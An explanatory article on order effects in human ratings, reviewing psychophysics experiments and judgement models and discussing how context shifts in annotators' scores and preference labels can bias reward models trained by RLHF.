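# Order effects in human ratings and in the feedback used to train AI systems

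## Ratings, preference labels and what is meant by an order effect

When people rate a series of things, they judge each one partly by comparison with those they have just seen. The same item can therefore get different ratings in different sequences, and psychologists call this an order effect. In a well-known example from moral judgement, Allen Parducci's *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968) describes how people rate poisoning a neighbour's barking dog as worse when it follows mild misdeeds than when it follows grave ones.

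Order effects matter to developers of AI systems, who train language models partly on ratings and choices that people make one after another. If the order changes those judgements, the training data reflect the order as well as what people think of the replies.

Poisoning the dog is a useful example because people hardly regard it as a borderline case. In Birnbaum's *Morality Judgments* (1972), 81 undergraduates rated sixteen of Parducci's items on a nine-point scale from "not particularly bad or wrong" to "extremely evil". Poisoning the dog was rated worst, with an average of 8.05, and keeping a dime found in a telephone booth was rated mildest, with 1.21. (Birnbaum printed the scores reversed, as 1.95 and 8.79, so that low numbers meant bad acts.) These averages come from a single list, in which the other acts were milder. Parducci's result implies that poisoning the dog would have scored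 lower on a list of graver acts.

### The parts of a rating

Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, put the general point strongly: people cannot use a rating scale in an absolute way, and rely on reference points from recent experience instead. A simple equation separates what a rater thinks from what the sequence adds:

R = u + c + error

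Here u is the latent judgement, the rater's underlying evaluation of the item, and R is the numerical rating the rater reports. The context shift, c, is the part of the rating that comes from earlier items or ratings. The error is random and equally likely to raise or lower the rating.

For example, a rater might privately think a reply is worth 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 (u = 4), having just given an excellent reply a 7. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the rater now gives 3.5 on average, c is −0.5 and the shift is a contrast, a move away from the earlier item. If the rater gives 4.5 on average, c is +0.5 and the shift is an assimilation, a move towards it. Items further back may also influence the rating, and the lag of an influence is how many items back it comes from. Shifts of −0.4 from the previous reply (lag 1) and −0.1 from the one before it (lag 2) add up to c = −0.5.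 Drift is a slow change in how the rater uses the scale. A rater who grows stricter by 0.01 of a point with each item reaches c = −0.5 after fifty items, whatever those items were.

Contrast, a mixture of lags, and drift have each produced the same 3.5 here, and a rater who thought the reply was worth 3.5 would produce it too. A single rating is not enough to distinguish these cases. Decontamination, Mozer and colleagues' term for estimating u by modelling c and removing it, requires a sequence of ratings.

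An act does not always look better when people judge it after a worse one. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments, with 6,075 US adults, on how people condemn moral transgressions of different severity. Participants who judged a lesser transgression first readily condemned the worse one more. Those who judged the worse one first often condemned the lesser one just as strongly, although simple contrast would predict leniency. The researchers' explanation is that calling one wrong less bad than another can look to others like excusing it. People who score AI replies for harmfulness may feel a similar pressure, though these experiments did not test that.

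The equation also assumes that u exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether feedback labels reflect genuine preferences, describe an annotator who gave the same exchange (a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return) ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They found 44 cases in one dataset where an annotator had rated an identical prompt and reply at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no real opinion. Their analysis did not include what each annotator had rated just before, so some of the swings could be context shifts, but removing c will not recover an opinion that a person does not have.

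### Earlier items, position in the session, and side

Researchers use "order effect" for at least three different things, and the remedies differ.

How earlier items affect a rating depends on what the rater has just seen. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row than they might have after more objective ones. This is a contrast effect, though the evidence is one person's impression rather than a measurement. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which the researchers suggest may partly explain why the annotators' scores disagreed.

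Position within a session means how far along the rater is. A tired or bored rater may rate the two-hundredth reply more harshly or hastily than the second, regardless of the one just before it. Drift is an effect of this kind. It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The September 2026 version of Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still listed the effect of repetitive labelling on a person's preferences as an open question.

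Side is a reply's position, first or second, when a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset of human judgements on model replies, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second reply in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that annotators may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second replies. Annotators also scored each reply's helpfulness separately, and the second reply scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. These scores do not show which explanation is right, because annotators could see both replies when they scored them.

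Showing the same pair again with the sides swapped is a better test. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and language models evaluate replies in several languages, did this for a random 10% of comparisons. People were more than 90% consistent on average. Some of the remaining changes would be ordinary inconsistency, so side cannot have mattered much there. Language models that act as judges can favour one side more strongly. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares three of them with human choices on pairs in random order. The human choice was the second reply almost exactly half the time, but all three models favoured it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it over 60% of the time.

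Randomising the side on which each reply appears stops side bias from favouring one source of replies. It does not remove the influence of earlier items in the session. A rater who has just read ten brilliant replies may be influenced by them when judging a mediocre one, whichever side it is on. This influence is therefore harder to see in a finished dataset, and it is the main subject from here on.

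### How human feedback becomes a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, and people judge the replies. The developer then trains a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number as a score. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it writes replies that the reward model scores highly. People judge only a sample of replies, and the reward model scores the rest.

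People mainly judge replies either by scoring one on a scale, often from 1 to 5, or by choosing the better of two, which gives a preference label. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on preference labels and keep scores as extra information. They can also turn scores into preference labels by pairing the highest-scoring reply with a lower-scoring one. Many labelling forms let people say how much better the preferred reply is, but developers often reduce the answer to a win or loss before training.

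Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and preference labels from the same people. Their annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities, then compared the two replies on a six-step scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". Annotators could not choose a tie, but they could declare both replies invalid. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the choices recorded differences that the five-point score did not.

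Developers fit the reward model to scores and to choices in different ways. With scores, they can use regression, which adjusts the model to minimize the squared differences between its predictions and the human scores. The regression target therefore includes any c in the scores.

With choices, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two latent judgements into a probability:

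P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If u_A = 2 and u_B = 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The rater should pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal values give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. (The units are those of the formula, and do not correspond to points on a rating scale.)

The developer does not know u, so the reward model uses its own scores in place of u_A and u_B. Training adjusts those scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising a loss for each pair, −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply). If the model scores the chosen reply one unit higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen reply one unit lower, the loss is 1.31 and the label changes the scores more. Every wrong label therefore affects the scores, and the effect is largest where the model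 had ranked the replies correctly.

The formula fits the equation for ratings quite neatly. Suppose that a rater forms an R for each reply and picks the higher one. If the difference between the two random errors follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, the Bradley-Terry formula follows, with u + c in place of u:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−((u_A + c_A) − (u_B + c_B))))

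Only the difference between the two replies matters, so a constant added to both cancels. If the previous item makes a rater equally harsh towards both replies, the rater will choose just as before, which is an advantage of choices over scores. A shift that affects only one reply does change its chance of winning. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from A lowers that chance from 0.73 to 0.62.

### When is the context shift harmless?

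For human feedback, it matters whether c is harmless noise or a systematic error that a model can learn. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes ordinary RLHF practice as assuming that judgements from different annotators, framings and contexts are interchangeable, so that one label per pair is enough and the fitting converges on the true ordering. Under this assumption, c may well exist, but it averages out.

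A reward model receives the prompt and the reply, but not what the rater read beforehand. If the items are in random order, the context effect c is unrelated to the text and averages out over many scores. With choices, it doesn't average out completely. Suppose the true difference between A and B is 1, and context adds 1 to that difference half the time and subtracts 1 the other half. A then wins 88% of the time in the favourable contexts and 50% in the others, or 69% overall. A model fitted to those labels would rank A and B correctly but underestimate the difference, at 0.8.

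A reward model learns a bias when c is correlated with something in the model's input. If medical replies in a labelling queue always came after a run of excellent replies about programming, contrast would lower the medical scores, and a reward model trained on them would learn that medical replies are worse. More labels from the same queue would make this biased estimate more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly separate variability that reveals a weak preference from variability that tracks features a model should not learn, with presentation order as one of their examples.

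Agreement between annotators does not protect against this. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each task, dropped the tasks where those three were still far apart, and then dropped the pairs with no clear winner. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a measure where 1 is perfect. This is a sensible way to remove random error, but if three annotators had worked through the same queue in the same order, their judgements could have shifted in the same way, and this kind of filter would have kept their labels as reliable.

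Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing whether a person's preferences change with the order of presentation. This test requires a dataset with randomised order. Their own experiments covered repetition over time and changes of wording. They had to choose datasets carefully even for those experiments, because in more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same reply twice.

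## What laboratory experiments found about successive ratings

Context shifts are hard to measure in human feedback because nobody knows what u is. Psychologists avoid this problem with a task called absolute identification. A participant learns a label for each item in a set whose items differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of increasing loudness. The label is usually the item's rank, from 1 to 10. The experimenter then presents the items one at a time in random order, and the participant tries to label each one correctly. In many of these experiments, the participant is shown the correct answer after each response.

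This task is a good test of how people use a rating scale because every item has a correct label, so the experimenter can calculate the error in each response. The order is random, so tone 5 is as likely to follow a loud tone as a quiet one. If people give tone 5 higher labels after loud tones than after quiet ones, the difference is a context shift.

### How many labels people can use reliably

People are surprisingly bad at absolute identification. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) compiles results from experiments going back to the 1950s and reports performance in bits, a measure of how closely responses correspond to items. Someone who perfectly identifies two equally likely items transmits 1 bit, with four items it is 2 bits, and with eight it is 3, so a limit of b bits is equivalent to 2ᵇ perfectly identified items. The last column below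 applies that formula to some of the paper's figures.

| What people judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness or sweetness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Pitch of a tone | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5.3 to 8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 8.6 to 11.3 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7.0 to 22.6 |

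A limit of 2 bits, which is typical for tones, is the amount of information that four labels carry when used without mistakes. The participant may well use all ten labels, but with so many mistakes that the responses carry no more information than that.

People confuse neighbouring items in a larger set, even though they can distinguish the same two items almost perfectly when there are no others. Spacing the items more widely hardly helps. In one experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, tones covering 363 to 652 Hz were about as hard to identify as tones covering 420 to 563 Hz. Practice usually helps only a little, though one experiment found a larger improvement. People make fewer mistakes at the ends of the range than in the middle, partly because at the ends they can be wrong in only one direction.

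These limits apply to items that differ in one simple respect. A language model's reply can be good or bad in many ways, so a rater is not limited to conveying 2 bits of information about it. The results are still a reason to give little weight to the difference between a 6 and a 7 on a ten-point scale.

### Assimilation to the last item, contrast with earlier ones

In *Sequential effects in absolute judgments of loudness* (Holland and Lockhead, 1968), three graduate students labeled tones at ten loudness levels and were told the correct answer after each response. They were right in about a third of 8,100 responses. When tone 5 or 6 followed another 5 or 6, the average response was 5.5, which was exactly right. The average rose to 6.3 when the previous tone was 9 or 10 and fell to 4.7 when it was 1 or 2, a difference of 0.8 of a category in each direction. This shift toward the previous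 tone, called assimilation, was strongest for tones in the middle of the range.

Tones further back had the opposite effect. Averaged over all the tones that followed, a 9 or 10 raised the next response by 0.40 and lowered the one after that by 0.20. The contrast was stronger at lags 2 and 3 than at lags 4 and 5, and some of it remained at lag 8.

These shifts can add up. When tone 5 or 6 came straight after a very quiet tone, with mostly loud tones before that, the average response was 4.4. When it came straight after a very loud tone, with mostly quiet tones before that, the average was 6.6. The order of the previous four tones therefore changed the average response by 2.2 categories on a ten-point scale. The students identified the loudest tone correctly 62% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time in the first kind of sequence and 91% in the second.

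Holland and Lockhead checked some simpler explanations. The students did not appear to overcorrect after mistakes, since their average response was 5.49 after an error two steps too high and 5.46 after one two steps too low. They repeated their last response slightly more often than chance would predict, in 13.8% of trials, as people might when they are unsure. But their responses also shifted across the whole scale, which repetition alone would not cause.

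Most people who rate things never learn a correct answer, so it matters whether the pattern also appears without feedback. Ward and Lockhead (1970), in *Sequential Effects and Memory in Category Judgments*, ran the loudness task with and without feedback, with three participants in each version. With feedback, they found almost the same pattern as Holland and Lockhead, and Stewart and colleagues show that a 1997 experiment by Lacouture fits it too. Without feedback, assimilation to the previous tone was about as strong, but responses also assimilated to the tone two trials back (lag 2). The effect was close to zero at lag 3, and contrast began only at lag 4. Ward and Lockhead suggest that people without feedback use their own last response as a reference point. That response has already shifted towards the tone before it, so the error carries over into the next response.

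Jesteadt, Luce and Green (1977), in *Sequential Effects in Judgments of Loudness*, doubted that the effects go back so far. If one tone changes the next response, and that response changes the one after it, averages will show an effect from two trials back even if people use nothing earlier than the previous trial. In their analysis of another loudness experiment, with four listeners, the current tone explained 72.6% of the variance in responses. Adding the previous tone and response raised this to 74.1%, and adding earlier trials brought no further improvement. But when they applied Ward and Lockhead's method to the same data, the effects again seemed to go back several trials.

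Their objection explains why assimilation lasts longer without feedback better than it explains contrast. If assimilation passes from one response to the next, its effect on later responses should also be assimilation. Explained variance is also a poor way to detect such small effects. If the loudest tones shift a later response by 0.2 of a category, and tones nearer the middle shift it proportionately less, the effect accounts for only about 0.25% of the variance. The evidence for assimilation at lag 1 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for contrast at longer lags.

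### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

Uncertainty makes assimilation stronger. In a 1971 experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, Ward and Lockhead asked people to identify the lengths of lines, then made the lines dimmer and showed them more briefly. Responses moved further towards the previous line. In another test, participants had nothing to judge. They guessed a label and then saw a supposedly correct one, and their next guess still moved towards the label they had just seen. Raters plausibly also rely more on context when they are unsure, such as when a reply covers a subject they don't know, but these experiments involved only lines and guesses.

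People did not assimilate towards their own previous response in either test. This may be because they had feedback, which was a better guide. Jesteadt and colleagues got a different result when listeners received no feedback and chose their own numbers to match the loudness of each tone. If the previous number was 10% higher, the current one was about 4% higher, other things being equal. The previous tone had a slight contrast effect. When the researchers left the previous response out of the calculation, the previous tone appeared to cause assimilation instead.

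The similarity of successive items also matters. Luce, Nosofsky, Green and Smith (1982) used four kinds of sequence, in each of which every loudness was equally common. People confused tones of neighbouring loudness least when each tone was either the same as the last or one step away from it. They did worse when the next tone could be up to two steps away, worse still when the order was random, and worst when each tone was at least four steps from the last. Raw accuracy was higher with the large steps than with random order, but only because the large steps ruled out some possible mistakes. A recent, similar item seems to make a good reference point.

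Playing other sounds between trials can remove the effect. Jesteadt and colleagues asked listeners to compare the loudness of two tones, and played five random "erase" tones before the next pair. Responses no longer depended on the previous pair. The researchers still preferred to use the ordinary rating task and correct the ratings afterwards, because the paired task was slower and harder for listeners.

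People also remember a scale overnight, but not very well. After four days with one set of tones, Ward and Lockhead made the whole set 5 decibels louder without telling the participants. Neighbouring tones were 1 decibel apart, so each tone was now as loud as the tone five labels higher had been the day before. Applying the old scale exactly would have given an average response of 9.0, which is 3.5 too high. The average error rose by only 0.53 without feedback and 0.23 with it, so the participants had mostly fitted their labels to the new set. Raters who start on a better or worse batch of items might do the same, and then a 5 from one day would not mean the same as a 5 from the next.

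### Contrast when people sort items into two categories

When people sort items into only two groups, the effect of the previous item reverses. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2002), in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, played ten students ten tones, numbered from lowest to highest pitch. The five lowest tones belonged to one category and the five highest to the other, and the students saw the correct category after each response. They soon reached about 90% accuracy. The researchers examined responses to tones 5 and 6, on either side of the boundary, when they came straight after tone 1 or tone 10.

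Students were more likely to classify tone 5 correctly as low after tone 10 than after tone 1. Tone 5 sounds high compared with tone 1, the lowest tone, and after hearing tone 1 students tended to classify tone 5 as high. Assimilation would have produced the opposite result, by making tone 5 seem closer to tone 1 and so more clearly low. On the other tones, students were, if anything, slightly too likely to repeat their last response, so they had no general habit of switching categories.

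A second experiment used semicircles of different sizes, each with a line at a different angle, and found an effect about half as large in 23 people. The researchers excluded two others who noticed the trick pairs and tried to compensate. *Sequence effects in the categorization of tones varying in frequency* reports that tones up to two places back, not just the previous one, affected how people sorted the current tone.

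The two tasks produce opposite effects even in the same person. Stewart and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which participants alternated between blocks of identifying tones of different pitch and blocks of sorting them. They assimilated when they identified the tones and contrasted when they sorted them. The researchers had no explanation for this.

Ward and Lockhead had proposed a rule that fits these results. Under their rule, people assimilate when there are more than two items and each has its own label, and contrast when they only have to compare one item with another. They cite a 1937 study of loudness by Long as partial support. Long's participants assimilated in pilot work, where they knew exactly what range of sounds to expect, and contrasted in the main experiment, where they did not know the range.

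Yes/no labels, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", resemble the sorting task. If the same order effect occurs, a mildly insulting reply is more likely to be labeled "not harmful" when it follows a death threat, while a clear-cut case would hardly be affected. The effect on star ratings is harder to predict. They use several ordered labels, as in identification, but no reply has a correct number of stars, and raters rarely know in advance how good or bad the replies will get. The tone experiments therefore give good reason to expect an order effect in star ratings, but not to assume its direction.

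### Paintings, faces and moral judgements

More recent experiments often use the term "serial dependence" for assimilation to earlier items or responses. *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* (2026) compares it to taking a weighted average of past and present and describes it as subtle but very widespread.

Ratings move towards earlier ones even when people are judging by personal taste. In *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, Kim, Burr and Alais (2019) showed each participant a random 40 of 100 scenery and still-life paintings and found that ratings moved towards recent ones. In *Sequential dependency for affective appraisal of food images*, 1,278 people from 16 countries rated how pleasant and how arousing 60 pictures of food were. Both kinds of rating moved towards the previous one, and the arousal ratings depended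 on responses up to three pictures back.

People's ratings may be drawn towards their own last rating more than towards the last item. *Serial dependence in estimates of the monetary value of coins* reports a simple analysis in which estimates seemed to move towards the value of the previous set of coins. When the researchers also accounted for the previous response, estimates moved towards that response and away from the value of the previous coins. Jesteadt and colleagues had found the same pattern for loudness in 1977, possibly because the two effects arise at different stages. Shan, Hajonides and Myers (2025), in *Attractive serial dependence arises during decision-making*, discuss a model in which perception pushes the current item away from the last one and the decision then pulls it back.

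Order effects can also depend on how people respond. In *Serial dependence in time perception requires consistent motor responses* (2026), people judged how long something lasted, either by reproducing the duration or by classifying it. Each task had its own order effects, but these disappeared when the two tasks alternated. Asking raters a different kind of question after each item might therefore weaken the effect of the last answer, though judging a duration is very different from judging a text.

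Ratings of faces can show both assimilation and contrast in the same kind of experiment. Marini, Sutherland and colleagues (2026), in *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases*, asked people to rate the trustworthiness of two computer-generated faces in turn, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings of the second face moved towards the first by at most about 0.04 of a point when the first was visible for one second, and away from it by up to 0.08 when it was visible for nine seconds. Each group had 25 people, and the assimilation was only just statistically significant.

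Whether the two faces belonged to the same person made a larger difference. After a one-second view, ratings assimilated by up to 0.22 of a point when both faces were versions of the same person, and contrasted by up to 0.08 when they were not. If the same pattern holds for AI replies, ratings of two answers to the same prompt might assimilate, while ratings of unrelated answers might contrast. Raters also spend far longer than a second on most replies, which might favour contrast. Both guesses need testing on text, because reading is quite different from staring at a face.

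Order also affected moral judgements in the first experiment in *Reluctance to Downplay*, where 1,168 people rated how much to punish two celebrities accused of sexual misconduct, on a scale from 0 to 10. The less serious case received 4.92 when people judged it first and 5.49 when they judged it after the more serious one, which looks like assimilation. But the more serious case also received a higher rating when it came second, 7.85 rather than 7.57, which looks like contrast. People were harsher on whichever case they judged second, so neither assimilation nor contrast alone can explain both results.

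## Models of how people judge an item by comparison with recent ones

Psychologists have proposed several models to explain why ratings move towards some earlier items and away from others. The models differ on what people remember from earlier items and what they compare the current item with. A correction for order effects that suits one model can make the ratings worse if a different model is right.

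Most of the evidence comes from judgments of tones and lines. Below, uₙ is the current item's value in steps of the scale, so the fifth tone on a ten-tone scale has u = 5. The previous item has the value uₙ₋₁, the one before that uₙ₋₂, and so on.

### Judging only the difference from the last item

In the relative judgment model of Stewart and colleagues, people remember the last tone and its correct label, but not how loud a "5" should be. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one sounds three steps louder, they answer 7.

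The model has three equations. The first gives the difference between the two tones:

Dₙ = A ln(Xₙ / Xₙ₋₁)

Here X is the physical intensity of a tone and A is a constant for the sense involved. The logarithm turns equal ratios of intensity into equal steps, so for evenly spaced tones Dₙ is proportional to uₙ − uₙ₋₁. The second equation adds some confusion with earlier differences:

D*ₙ = Dₙ + α₁Dₙ₋₁ + α₂Dₙ₋₂ + …

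The weights α₁, α₂ and so on lie between 0 and 1, and they get smaller for older differences. The third equation turns the result into a response:

Rₙ = Fₙ₋₁ + D*ₙ / λ + noise

Fₙ₋₁ is the correct label that the participant saw as feedback on the previous tone. The constant λ is the difference that the participant treats as one step of the scale.

As an invented example, suppose the last three tones are 2, 8 and 5, α₁ is 0.1, the other weights are zero, and the participant knows the size of a step exactly. The true difference from 8 to 5 is −3, but a tenth of the earlier difference of +6 is added to it, so it seems like −2.4. The average response is therefore 8 − 2.4 = 5.6, which is closer to 8 and further from 2 than the correct answer of 5.

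Collecting the terms for each tone gives the general pattern, again with the size of a step known exactly:

Rₙ = uₙ + α₁uₙ₋₁ − (α₁ − α₂)uₙ₋₂ − (α₂ − α₃)uₙ₋₃ − … + noise

The terms between uₙ and the noise make up the context shift, c. The previous tone has a positive weight, which produces assimilation. As long as each α is smaller than the one before, older tones have negative weights, which produce contrast. The model's main attraction is that a single assumption about confused differences produces both effects.

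The noise explains why people can use so few labels reliably. A participant who hears a louder tone after a 4 has six labels left to choose from, 5 to 10, but only four after a 6. Stewart and colleagues assume that the same limited capacity covers all the remaining labels, so people make more mistakes when more labels remain. Spacing the tones more widely hardly helps because it does not change the number of labels. In their experiment, only 1.2% of responses were on the wrong side of the previous label, so people were nearly always right about the direction of the change.

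Annotators rarely see a correct answer after each item, so the version of the model without feedback is more relevant to them. In that version, the person's own last response replaces Fₙ₋₁, errors included, much as Ward and Lockhead had suggested. If λ is exact and the ends of the scale are ignored, adding up these errors over a session gives, apart from a constant:

Rₙ = uₙ + α₁uₙ₋₁ + α₂uₙ₋₂ + α₃uₙ₋₃ + … + all the noise so far

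All the weights are now positive, so the model predicts assimilation at every lag. This matches the assimilation Ward and Lockhead found at lags 1 and 2 without feedback, but not the contrast they found from lag 4. Ratings should also wander as noise accumulates. In simulations by Stewart and colleagues, removing feedback reduced the information that responses carried about the current tone from 1.23 bits to 0.73.

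The researchers tested the role of feedback by occasionally making it false. Nineteen students identified ten tones, and on 5% of trials the "correct" label they saw was one step off. If people judge a tone by adding its difference from the last tone to the last label, the next response should also be off by one step. It moved by 0.57 of a step. People who relied on a remembered scale might also respond to false feedback, by shifting the scale after an apparent mistake. But the next response moved even when the false feedback agreed with a wrong response, which would have given them no reason to shift the scale. The result supports the use of the last label as a starting point, though 0.57 is well short of 1. The researchers suggest that people may also have compared the tone with the one two places back.

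In an experiment by Stewart and Chater, people heard sounds at eight loudness levels, each presented as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed, the previous sound had less influence on the response, and accuracy fell. If earlier items only distorted an otherwise absolute judgement, weakening their influence should have made people more accurate.

### Choosing among remembered examples

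In *The Dynamics of Scaling*, Petrov and Anderson propose a model called ANCHOR, in which people have a longer memory. For each label, they remember a typical example, called an anchor. An item brings one of the anchors to mind, and the person then checks whether the two match.

Each anchor gets a score that depends on how similar it is to the item and how often and how recently the person has used its label:

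scoreᵢ = −|M − Aᵢ| + H × Bᵢ

M is how large the item seems, Aᵢ is the remembered size of anchor i, and H is the weight given to past use. Bᵢ is the anchor's activation, the logarithm of the sum of 1/√t over all its past uses, where t is the number of seconds since each use. The probability of choosing an anchor is proportional to exp(scoreᵢ / T), so a smaller T makes the anchor with the highest score more likely to be chosen.

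Suppose an item falls halfway between the anchors for 4 and 5. The person used the label 5 four seconds ago and the label 4 thirty-six seconds ago, and had used neither label before that. With Petrov and Anderson's typical values for ratings without feedback (H = 0.1 and T = 0.05), and ignoring memory errors, the person is nine times as likely to choose the anchor for 5 as the one for 4. After many uses of both labels, one recent use makes much less difference.

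The person then compares the item with the chosen anchor and may move the answer up or down by one or two labels. Petrov and Anderson found that a mismatch usually had to reach about 0.6 to 1 step before people corrected it. The half-step mismatch in the example would therefore go uncorrected, and the answer would be 5. This pulls responses toward recently used labels, an effect called assimilation.

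The anchors also move, which has the opposite effect, contrast. After each item, the anchor for the label used shifts 30% of the way towards that item. Suppose the anchors for 4 and 5 are at 4.0 and 5.0, and the person gives a 5 to an item worth 5.4. The anchor for 5 moves to 5.12, and the midpoint between the anchors rises from 4.50 to 4.56. An item worth 4.53 was closer to the anchor for 5 before the shift and is now closer to the anchor for 4. A run of high items therefore lowers later ratings.

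With feedback, each anchor averages only items that really have its label. It therefore stays in about the right place, and only the assimilation from recent use remains. Without feedback, both assimilation and contrast occur, and contrast is stronger in most simulations.

Petrov and Anderson tested this by having people rate, on a nine-point scale, the distance between two dots on a screen. Some blocks of trials contained mostly long distances and others mostly short ones. They measured how much higher people rated the same middle distance in the "long" blocks than in the "short" blocks.

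| | People | Full model | Without moving anchors | Without the effect of past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (24 people) | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Without feedback (40 people) | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.26 | −0.62 |

Only the full model predicted the right sign in both rows, although it greatly overestimated the contrast in the second. The reversal matters when applying laboratory results to annotation, because an effect found in an experiment with feedback may have the opposite sign in people who never see a correct answer.

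Without feedback, ratings also rose by about half a point over the 450 trials, and people used the middle of the scale more and more. The model reproduced roughly half of the rise. This is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Petrov and Anderson made the model's upward corrections slightly easier than its downward ones after seeing the rise in their data.

ANCHOR does not reproduce some details of the order effects found with feedback. When Stewart and colleagues simulated it, they found assimilation to items two or more trials back, where people show contrast. They also point out that making a recent label more likely is not the same as pulling every response towards the last item. In the experiments, the pull grew as the current and previous items became more different, but in ANCHOR an anchor very different from the current item is unlikely to be chosen.

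### Moving the boundaries between categories

Treisman and Williams (1984), in *A Theory of Criterion Setting With an Application to Sequential Dependencies*, attribute order effects to changes in the boundaries between labels. For example, a person might call anything above 4.5 a "5". In their theory, people compare each item only with these boundaries, which have long-term positions but move a little from trial to trial.

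Two processes move the boundaries between labels. The first, tracking, makes the last response more likely to be repeated, on the assumption that things in the world tend to stay as they are. After a 5, the boundary below it moves down and the one above it moves up, so more items count as a 5. This causes assimilation. The second, stabilization, moves boundaries towards recent items. If every item were above the highest boundary, all would get the top label and the labels wouldn't distinguish between them, so it makes sense to raise the boundaries. The same item then gets a lower label, which is contrast.

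In 1985, Treisman extended the theory to scales with many labels. According to Stewart and colleagues, tracking in that version causes larger shifts that fade faster, so assimilation is stronger at lag 1 and contrast is stronger at longer lags.

Treisman and Williams suggest that each trial adjusts the boundary, and that each adjustment then shrinks by a fixed amount per trial until it reaches zero. The current boundary is its long-term position plus all the remaining adjustments. They fitted this rule to a 1956 experiment by Howarth and Bulmer, in which ten people said whether they had seen a flash. The flash was the same every time and so faint that people saw it on about half the trials.

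In the fitted model, a "yes" lowers the boundary by 0.208 on the next trial, 0.140 on the one after and 0.072 on the third, and has almost no effect after that. A "no" raises it by the same amounts. These amounts are in standard deviations of the random variation in how bright the flash seems. After three yeses, the adjustments add up to −0.42, and the chance of another yes is about 68%. After three noes, the chance of a yes is about 35%. The flash was identical in both cases, so this difference is entirely an order effect.

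Runs of the same answer can't be caused mainly by people's eyesight becoming more and less sensitive over time, although that would also produce them. Howarth and Bulmer sometimes left out the flash for three trials in a row, which forced three noes. These affected the next answer just as much as three ordinary noes did.

This assimilation need not conflict with the contrast that appeared when students sorted tones into two categories, because Howarth and Bulmer's flash never varied, so there was no brighter or dimmer flash to contrast it with. Treisman and Williams also cite a 1967 experiment in which people labelled two tones "loud" or "soft" without feedback. People tended to repeat their last response, but the last tone itself had the opposite effect. Tracking and stabilization together can explain both effects.

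The theory predicts the size of the effects less well. In Treisman's version, a boundary moves less the further it is from the item, so assimilation should be strongest between similar items. As with ANCHOR, the experiments with tones found the opposite. Petrov and Anderson also object that the theory gives no detailed account of how people choose the boundaries' long-term positions, which is most of what they have to do when using an unfamiliar scale.

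### Comparing an item with the whole set

In Parducci's range-frequency theory, people compare each item with a whole set of others, and the one they saw last has no special role. The item's rating is a compromise between its position in the range, from the lowest item in the set to the highest, and its rank. Rank matters because people also try to use all the labels about equally often.

For an item of value u in a set of N different items:

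range value = (u − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

frequency value = (rank − 1) / (N − 1), counting ranks from the lowest

judgement = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The weight w is often about a half. The judgement runs from 0 to 1, so the rating on a scale from 1 to 7 is 1 + 6 × judgement. The table shows this calculation for an item of value 5 in two sets with the same lowest and highest items.

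| Set | Range value of the 5 | Frequency value of the 5 | Judgement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 4/9 = 0.444 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.597 | 4.58 |
| 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 4/9 = 0.444 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.347 | 3.08 |

The same item loses 1.5 points because more of the others are better than it. The theory predicts this kind of contrast and no assimilation. The theory fits the moral judgements in which poisoning a dog seems worse among mild misdeeds, and it predicts the direction of Petrov and Anderson's results without feedback. It does not explain why the direction reversed when people received feedback.

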